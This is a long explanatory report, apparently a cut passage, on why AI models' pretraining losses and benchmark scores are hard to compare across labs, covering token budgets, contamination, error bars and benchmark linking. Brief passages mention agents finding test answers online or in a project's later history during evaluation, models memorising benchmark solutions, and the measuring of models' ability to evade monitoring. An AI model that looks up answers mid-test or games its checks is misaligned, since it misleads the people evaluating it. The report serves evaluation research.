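The ratio also depends on a laboratory using one tokenizer throughout its series, or correcting for changes. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a switch to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each new token holds 5% more of OpenAI's code on average, every model since GPT-4o would appear about 0.04 worse than it should next to GPT-4. The measured decline between 2022 and early 2026 was only about 0.07 or 0.08, so correcting for the switch would make that decline much steeper and cut the acceleration from seven times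 to four or five.

The sevenfold figure also depends on how one fits the trend, and METR later gave a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

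A large ratio can therefore reflect a slow start. At METR's rates, OpenAI's loss fell by a total of about 0.19 over four years, made up of the three and a quarter years before the bend and the nine months after it. A laboratory whose loss on the same text fell by a steady 0.047 a year would have made equal progress over that time with a ratio of 1.

*gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argues that this is roughly what happened. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements and a stock of unused computing power in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the five or six months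 between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for one. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim that it is certain. It fits the public record well, and it would mean that the acceleration is partly a one-off catch-up. Whether or not it is correct, the ratio describes OpenAI's progress relative to its own past and cannot be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

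Even a perfectly comparable loss would describe only the base model. Kaplan's evidence on this point consists of models with similar losses and different scores on an internal index that Anthropic calculates from benchmark results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but oaoage gives their index scores as 130, 133 and 140. It also lists four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
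|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first among these models by loss but third on the index. From GPT-4o to o3, the index score rises by 22 points while loss falls by 0.002. The reinforcement learning that made o1 and o3 reasoning models comes after pretraining, so pretraining loss does not reflect it.

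The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gives more support for using loss as a common measure. OpenAI trained neither as a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide among models with similar post-training, much as parameter counts are within one model family.

A longer stretch of OpenAI's curve has the same problem. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though they came out almost three years apart. The blog concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

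In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but two capability indices calculated from test results, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, did not start rising faster. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers, which is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes, so the indices may have risen through better reasoning before 2026 and more through better base models since. METR calls this a hypothesis, in a research note that received less review than its usual reports. If it is right, the same fall in loss can bring different gains in ability, even within one company.

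### How much ability improves at a fixed loss

For open-weight models, outsiders can run the comparison themselves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model in a form that does not depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a formula of this type:

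index score = constant + slope × loss + yearly gain × years

If two models have the same loss, the one released a year later would be expected to score 6.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ivanov divides the first rate by the second and concludes that ability at a fixed loss rises 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

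The formula explains 90% of the variation in index scores, which is impressive for a measure that doesn't test finished models. But the wide range of model sizes helps, just as training compute predicts ability better across a wide range than a narrow one. The fit would probably be worse among leading models with similar losses. Release date is also a crude stand-in for post-training. Two models with the same release date and loss get the same predicted score, even if one developer did far more reinforcement learning.

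The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of measuring loss on code, since developers have trained recent models on more of it. Ivanov used three mixtures of text, drawn from web pages, code and miscellaneous sources, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, though losses on individual datasets sometimes agreed less well. The main result barely depended on which mixture he used. These findings make Ord's explanation less likely but do not rule it out for OpenAI's models, which are not in Ivanov's sample. OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

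Ivanov is unsure whether the 52% applies to closed models. If it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, because developers could still improve models through post-training and longer reasoning.

### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. His other two objections concern how developers would respond to a limit.

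A developer can shift a model's measured loss through its choice of training set-up or evaluation format. Suppose a developer alters a model so that at every step it gives 10% of its probability to a symbol that never appears, and reduces all the other probabilities in proportion. The ranking of the real tokens stays the same, and the developer can remove the symbol before anyone uses the model. But log-perplexity rises by −ln(0.9), or 0.105, which is more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In Ivanov's more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable. An auditor would catch tricks as crude as these, though perhaps not subtler ones. A developer who wanted to look strong in a ranking could lower the loss by training on text that resembles the test.

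Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This safety policy argument also matters for comparison, because if several laboratories stopped at the same loss and competed on post-training, loss would no longer distinguish their models.

Kaplan therefore proposes tracking several measures together: overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. The objections to loss are stronger against using it as the only measure than against publishing it. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange may suggest.

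### What a shared test text would change

Laboratories could make their losses comparable by testing every base model on the same documents, with the same amount of preceding text, and reporting bits per byte. One existing set of shared test documents is *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from 546 domains of English and code.

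A single average loss hides differences between domains. Suppose model P has a loss of 0.60 bits per byte on code and 0.90 on prose, while model Q has 0.70 and 0.80. If code makes up 80% of the test text and prose the rest, P has the lower average, 0.66 against 0.72. If code makes up 20%, Q has the lower average, 0.78 against 0.84. Laboratories would have to agree on the mixture or, better, publish a loss for each domain.

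They would also have to keep the text out of training, because a model that has memorised a document predicts it almost perfectly. OpenAI's private code is fairly safe from this, but competitors cannot test their models on it unless OpenAI hands it over. New documents, such as those Ivanov used, work only until developers include them in their next training run. An outside organisation could hold a secret text, but it would need access to base models, which the leading laboratories rarely give.

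With these arrangements, a reader could tell which laboratory's model better predicted a given kind of text. It would still be hard to infer how the models differ in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's graph. OpenAI's thresholds of 0.76 and 0.68 to 0.70 are also in its own units, so they would need to be recalculated for the new text.

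Even if laboratories measured loss on the same text, it would not capture the effects of post-training. OpenAI's models are already measured on a shared text, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss on it than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index.

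## Why do scores on the same benchmark disagree, and how large a gap counts?

Benchmarks test finished models, so they reflect the effects of post-training, which pretraining loss misses. But when two laboratories report scores on the same benchmark, part of the gap between their scores can come from how each one ran the test, and part from chance.

### From one problem to a published score

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. One concerns a program that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a variable holds. The tester gives the model a user's complaint and a copy of the code. The model changes the code, and the tester checks the fix by running tests that the model never sees. Each problem solved adds 0.2 percentage points to the model's score.

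The first choice a tester makes is the prompt. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation's prompt gives the problem, the available tools and the token budget, and tells the model not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function everywhere, including in the tests, and fail because the hidden tests still use the old name.

Prompt wording matters little on simpler benchmarks, at least for recent models. Epoch AI found that four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond had four different prompts and three different default temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of each token is). When it tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but runs with identical settings varied about as much, so the differences were not statistically significant. Prompts used to matter more,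 which may help explain the ten-point gap between two published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

The scaffold has a much larger effect, up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified for Kimi K2 Thinking, and Epoch AI finds that weaker models are especially sensitive to it. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold, test environment and token limits. Scores rose significantly, and its default chart now leaves out the older results. A score from January 2026 and one from March may therefore not be comparable, even though the same organisation ran the same benchmark. (Testers disagree about whether every model should get the same scaffold.)

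Scores also depend on the machine running the test. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 points between the most and the least generous allocations. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let agents solve problems they could not solve before. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

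Testers usually reach a model over the internet through a programming interface, and the choice of interface can affect the score. MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most companies support. OpenAI reported a much smaller effect, a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. In tau-bench, a second model plays a user whom the tested model has to help, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can also have a sizeable effect.

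With open-weight models, the tester also has to choose which company's servers to run the model on. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different companies, and every model's score varied with the company. Some companies cut answers short or rejected requests that came too fast. In one case the effort setting for gpt-oss never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally fixes such errors before publishing a score. It considers these faults the biggest source of evaluation errors and finds that they affect new models most.

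Testers leave out problems that won't run reliably on their machines. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI runs 484. A model with 80% on 477 problems would score 76.3% on all 500 if it failed the other 23, but the actual effect is probably far smaller. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 problems it excludes would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

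The hidden tests can also be wrong. In the type-hint problem, they require a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name. A model can fix the fault and still fail because it chose another name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this case from an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that required one way of writing the solution or checked for features that the description left out.

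Faulty tasks can change every model's score without changing the ranking much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a repaired version, 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking barely changed. Comparing one model's score on version 2.0 with another's on version 2.1 could therefore be badly misleading, but using either version for both models would usually give the same answer.

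Developers may also revise scores after publishing them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed several results for GPT-6 Astra after posting its announcement on 3 September. Two people who copied the table on different days could have different numbers for the same model.

### Token budgets

One of the most important test conditions for agents is how many tokens they may use before the tester stops them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave frontier models much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

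AISI therefore describes capability as a curve that shows a model's score at each budget. A single score is one point on that curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The token budget has an especially large effect on time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the frontier time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If two companies reported these figures for their models, a reader might conclude that one model could handle tasks seven times as long, even though the budget could explain the whole difference.

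Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low limit can also hide part of the progress between generations, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found that the frontier trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

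In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find that success rates typically rise by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in budget. However, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which follows four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, finds that these gains eventually shrink, although all the systems kept improving.

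If two models' curves have different slopes, which model ranks first can depend on the token budget. Suppose one model scores 50% with a million tokens and gains 5 points for each tenfold increase, while another scores 45% and gains 12 points. The first leads by 5 points at a million tokens, but the second leads by 2 points at ten million and by 9 at a hundred million. Each ranking is correct at its own budget, and the most useful one for a reader is the one measured closest to their own.

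The effect also depends on the benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical results behind AISI's article. It reports how six models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored on five benchmarks with the usual published budget and with a larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
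|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks fit AISI's figure of about 25% because AISI started from 1 million tokens. Some published tests already allow 7 or 16 million, and most of the improvement has happened by then. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped at any point. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems, so each is worth more than 8 points.

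McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. Measuring the whole curve costs much more than measuring a single score, especially at high budgets, where the best models differ most. AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs.

### One attempt against many

A tester must also decide how many attempts a model gets and which of them count. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly on each attempt. Its expected score on such questions is 60% with one attempt, 68% if the tester takes the most common of five answers, and 99% if at least one of the five must be correct. The same model can therefore get three different scores, and only the first describes what a user who asks once will get.

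In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, models could revise and resubmit their answers, and any correct submission earned credit. Compared with counting only the first submission, this raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. A programmer with good automatic tests can provide such feedback, but someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't.

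Developers have sometimes compared their own model's score from many attempts with a rival's score from one. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, using the most common of 64 answers to each problem ("cons@64"). Data Phoenix reports that Grok 3 scored 77.3% with a single attempt, and that an OpenAI employee objected to comparing the 93.3% with the 86.6% that o3-mini scored at its high setting. Grok 3's lead of about 7 points becomes a deficit of about 9 when each model has one attempt.

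Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied, "We just used the same method you guys used." He had a point. According to LatestLY, TechCrunch found that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with each other.

When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with GPT-4's 86.4%, and noted that the prompting techniques differed. The Decoder points out that Gemini led only under CoT@32, a more complex method that draws on 32 reasoned answers to each question. OpenAI had used the standard method, which shows the model five solved examples and takes one answer. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, the forum user patrickvonplaten collected scores from comparable set-ups, and Gemini Ultra's MMLU score there was 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. According to The Decoder, Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.10%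 within days, using elaborate prompting of its own.

Both companies disclosed the difference in method, but anyone who read only the headline scores would still have ranked the models in the wrong order. A score is hard to compare with others unless the number of attempts is given.

### Test questions in the training data

A model's training data can include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it raises the model's score without an equal rise in ability. For example, if a model could solve 60% of a benchmark's problems unaided but has memorized the answers to a random 10% of them, its expected score is 64%.

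SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case. Its problems come from 12 public software projects, so the human solutions are public too. In February 2026 OpenAI described an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. For some problems, each model reproduced the human solution or exact details of the task. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

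Memory can help even when a model does not recite a solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` setting that the problem did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting was probably added around version 4.1 of the software, which the public release notes confirm. A model without that knowledge could have written an equally good fix and failed.

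Contamination and faulty tests make very high scores on this benchmark hard to interpret. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%. R&D World lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 problems in their original form, the model passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. It may have passed some by guessing what a project's programmers would have done, and the benchmark's maintainers have repaired some problems over time. But an obvious alternative explanation is that the model remembered solutions, and readers cannot tell which explanation is right from the score alone.

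OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

An agent can also find an answer during the test, for instance on the internet or in a project's later history. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models, blocked both routes and reran the SWE-bench Multilingual benchmark. Scores changed by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.5 points for Cursor's Composer 2.5 and 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Unlike the faults in Terminal-Bench, this problem affects some models far more than others, so it can change their ranking.

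The usual protection is to write new questions and keep them private. Outsiders then cannot check the questions for faults, which matters because the audits found many.

### How much of a gap is luck?

Even under perfect conditions, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its creators could have written. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the score on the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

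standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 74% to 86%.

The error of a gap between two separate scores combines both of their errors:

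standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

With two scores near 80%, this gives 4.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 7.9, so the scores must differ by about 8 points, or 16 questions, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in 20. The next table repeats the calculation for benchmarks of different sizes.

| Questions | Standard error of an 80% score | Gap needed between two separate scores |
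|---|---|---|
| 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 4.2 points | 11.8 points |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 2.8 points | 7.9 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 5,761 (a version of BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

Many published gaps are smaller than this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests of professional work in tax, finance and law in which as little as 3 points separates the top 15 models. At scores near 80%, a benchmark would need almost 1,400 questions for a 3-point gap between two separate scores to count. Scores near 100% have smaller errors, but the gaps between them are also smaller. In OpenAI's table, six models scored from 92.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a gap of 3.4 points between the best and the worst. If each score came from a single run, that gap would have to be about 4.6 points to count.

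The formula understates the standard error if the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several answers wrong, so the test provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller found that correcting for this raised an Anthropic model's standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

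Scores also vary by chance because a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems by three models in two scaffolds. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness. Runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

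With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, single runs of two models on the same problems must differ by about 4.2 points before a reader can rule out chance variation between runs. Averaging five runs of each model lowers the required gap to 1.9 points. But repeated runs cannot remove the chance variation that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, unlimited runs would cut the standard error by at most 42%.

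Many testers ignore some of these sources of error. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of error of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5.

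The more rows a table has, the more likely it is that at least one shows a large gap by chance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 share 23 rows in OpenAI's table. Even if the two models were equally good at everything, we would expect about one of those rows to show a gap large enough to pass the usual significance test.

These margins don't account for differences in test conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, luck in the choice of questions could easily explain a gap of up to 5 points, but changing the scaffold has moved a single model's score by more than 7. If two laboratories used different scaffolds, a 7-point gap between their models could therefore come from the scaffolds alone. Adding more questions would narrow the margin of error but would not make that comparison fairer.

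### Comparing answers question by question

When both models answer the same questions, a tester can make a more precise comparison by looking at individual answers. Suppose two models take GPQA Diamond, and the first alone solves 14 questions while the second alone solves 6. On the other 178, both are right or both are wrong, so those questions don't favour either model. The gap and its standard error are

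gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b is the number of questions that only the first model solves and c the number that only the second solves. Here the gap is 8/198, or 4.0 points. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the margin at 95% is 4.4 points. If both scores are near 80%, comparing only the totals would give a margin of about 8.

The narrower margin still includes zero. For comparison, a fair coin tossed 20 times splits 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. It splits 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, which is rare enough to count under the usual 5% threshold.

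| Only the first model solves | Only the second model solves | Gap | Margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 4.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 15 | 5 | 5.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 34 | 26 | 4.0 points | 7.6 points |

As the last row shows, the method helps only when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. In that case, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them mostly intact. Miller calls the extra precision "free" because it requires no further testing, but it does require each model's result on every question, and developers usually publish only totals. Epoch AI publishes logs of the individual answers for most of the benchmarks it runs itself.

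Testers can also report a tie. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that ranks several models and keeps testing the pairs whose order is uncertain. It stops when every neighbouring pair is clearly separated or the budget runs out, and reports any pairs still uncertain as tied. When the procedure clearly separated two models, their order matched the full benchmark's 99% of the time. It used 2% of the questions, not counting an initial calibration on other models.

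### When equal totals hide different answers

Two models can get almost the same score on a large benchmark but differ on many of the questions they get right. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) analysed the results of 1,348 open-weight models, mostly older ones, on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. A small model based on Microsoft's Phi-3 got 3,253 right, and a distilled DeepSeek model got 3,239. Their totals differed by 14, but on 2,158 questions one model was right and the other wrong. The question-by-question formula gives a gap of 0.2 percentage points with a margin of 1.6, so the totals are statistically indistinguishable.

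Part of the disagreement was related to which answer was correct. Some models, for instance, do much better when the right answer is "Yes", and others when it is "No". The model BgGPT scored 49% on one 250-question task by getting all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong. A program that always answered "Yes" would get the same score, so the score shows almost nothing about the model's reasoning.

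Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score. They extended the usual formula relating ability and difficulty to the chance of success, p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability + easiness − distance + answer effect

The distance term places models and questions on a two-dimensional map, where a model does better on questions near it. The answer effect is a separate number for each model and each of 41 possible correct answers, such as "Yes" or "A". The procedure estimates all the terms together from the record of right and wrong answers.

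On the fitted score, which may not follow the raw totals exactly, the Phi model ranked 396th and the DeepSeek model 344th. Removing the answer effect moved the Phi model down to 814th and the DeepSeek model up to 97th. Both changes were extreme, since half of all models moved 61 places or fewer.

Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the adjusted ranking is the true one, because the answer effect can mix a preference for certain labels with real differences in the questions that have those answers. In a separate test of 17 models, they compared rankings based on answer labels, such as "A" or "B", with a ranking based on the text of the options. Removing the label effect lowered the correlation between the two from 0.98 to 0.88. They advise evaluators to decide first what the score is for, such as measuring performance in the answer format users will need, and then choose a scoring method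 that suits that purpose.

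## How can models with no benchmark in common be placed on one scale?

Exam designers have long had to compare people who took different tests. They do it by linking, which means using shared test-takers or questions to put the tests' scores on one scale. For the invented models A and B, linking would measure how much harder benchmark Y is than benchmark X.

### Linking in educational testing

The simplest way to link two tests is to have one group of people take both. For example, American colleges convert between scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main admissions exams, using tables based on the scores of students who took both.

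Two tests can also share questions. Suppose last year's students got 60% on every part of an exam, while this year's students get 70% on the questions repeated from last year and 60% on the new ones. The repeated questions show that this year's students are stronger, so the new questions must be harder than the ones they replaced.

AI models are well suited to taking both tests because their parameters normally stay the same during testing, so the order of the tests doesn't matter. A person may be tired or better practised by the second test. Shared questions are rarer because different teams usually write their benchmarks from scratch, but they do occur between versions of one benchmark. For example, 61 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had no defects, and those tasks could link it to the repaired version 2.1.

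Scores from two tests can be linked well only if both tests measure the same skill about equally reliably and the conversion comes out the same whichever group of test-takers it is based on. For example, a table converting algebra scores into reading scores would differ depending on whether it was based on engineering students or literature students, and neither version would work for everyone.

Congress asked the US National Research Council whether a single scale could connect the many achievement tests used by states and sold by publishers. In its 1999 report, *Uncommon Measures*, the council judged this infeasible because the tests differed too much in content, format and purpose. It accepted that a link between two particular tests could work under limited conditions.

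AI benchmarks differ from one another at least as much as those tests did. But the scale for American schools was meant to report individual students' scores, many of which were close together. AI models from different years are often so far apart that even a rough link between benchmarks is enough to rank them correctly. The council's warning applies more strongly to comparisons among the few leading models in any one month.

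### A bridge between models A and B

A bridge model has scores on both benchmark X and benchmark Y. Suppose model A scored 80% on X and model B scored 40% on Y. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, A is more capable when Y is less than 1.79 units harder than X.

Suppose a third model, M, scores 90% on X and 30% on Y. M's ability is then 2.20 units above the difficulty of X (ln(0.9/0.1)) and 0.85 units below that of Y. Y is therefore 3.04 units harder than X, which puts B 1.25 units ahead of A. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 93% for B on X and 16% for A on Y.

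Now replace M with another model, N, which scores 85% on X and 50% on Y.

| Bridge model | Score on X | Score on Y | How much harder Y is | More capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90% | 30% | 3.04 units | B, by 1.25 |
| N | 85% | 50% | 1.73 units | A, by 0.06 |

The two bridges give estimates of Y's difficulty that differ by 1.31 units, which is enough to change the answer. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference if the benchmarks are reasonably large. With 200 questions in each, chance errors in the four bridge scores would typically produce a difference of about 0.37 units.

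Different slopes can't explain the disagreement either. M did better than N on X and worse on Y. If each model had a single ability, and scores rose with ability on both benchmarks, the more capable model would score higher on both. Either the test conditions differed, or M and N have different strengths. If X tests mathematics and Y tests coding, for instance, N may be better at coding. In that case the conversion between X and Y depends on which model we use to calculate it, just as the conversion between algebra and reading depended on the students.

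Averaging the two bridges makes Y 2.39 units harder and puts B ahead by 0.60. But the disagreement between M and N implies a standard error of about 0.65 units, so the order of A and B is still uncertain. With ten bridges that varied as much as these two, the standard error would fall to 0.29, and a lead of 0.60 would be fairly convincing. Extra bridges help less if they all come from one developer whose models are unusually good at coding, because their errors are in the same direction.

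### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho and colleagues' method, which they call a Rosetta Stone for benchmarks, uses all the available overlap between models and benchmarks at once. They took the scores from Epoch AI's collection, which includes results from outside sources and from Epoch AI's own tests. Epoch AI's tests use consistent settings and often cover the same models. Ho and colleagues left out models with three scores or fewer because those add little overlap between benchmarks.

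The method then estimates an ability for each of the 179 models and a difficulty and a slope for each of the 38 benchmarks. That makes 255 numbers, or about one for every five of the 1,324 scores. The software starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and uses the formula to predict all the scores. It squares the difference between each prediction and the real score, adds up the squares, and adds a small penalty for large values. Then it adjusts the 255 numbers to minimize this total, which takes a few seconds. Finally, Ho and colleagues use the WinoGrande benchmark to set the scale's zero and unit.

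In a small version of the calculation, with both slopes fixed at 1 and no penalty, the best compromise between the conflicting bridges M and N makes Y 2.53 units harder than X. B therefore leads A by 0.74. The fit slightly misses all four bridge scores.

| Bridge model | Real score on X | Fitted score on X | Real score on Y | Fitted score on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90% | 86% | 30% | 32% |
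| N | 85% | 92% | 50% | 48% |

The result differs from the simple average of 0.60 because the software minimises errors in the scores themselves, and a given change in ability moves a score less when the score is near 100%. The fit produces one ability for each model, so the disagreement between M and N is visible only in the residuals, the errors that remain after fitting.

Ho and colleagues found that, in their own data, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. They treat its errors for Claude and Gemini models on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench as weak evidence that laboratories optimise their models for different skills.

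They also compared the abilities with METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but for only about ten models.

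This is good evidence that the method puts models from different years in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence that the method can rank models released in the same month, because any two measures that rise from one generation to the next will correlate strongly over several years. The ten most capable models in the 2025 data were all within about 0.2 units of each other. Ho and colleagues estimated that leading models improve by 0.55 units a year, so a 0.2-unit gap is less than five months of progress.

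### The Epoch Capabilities Index

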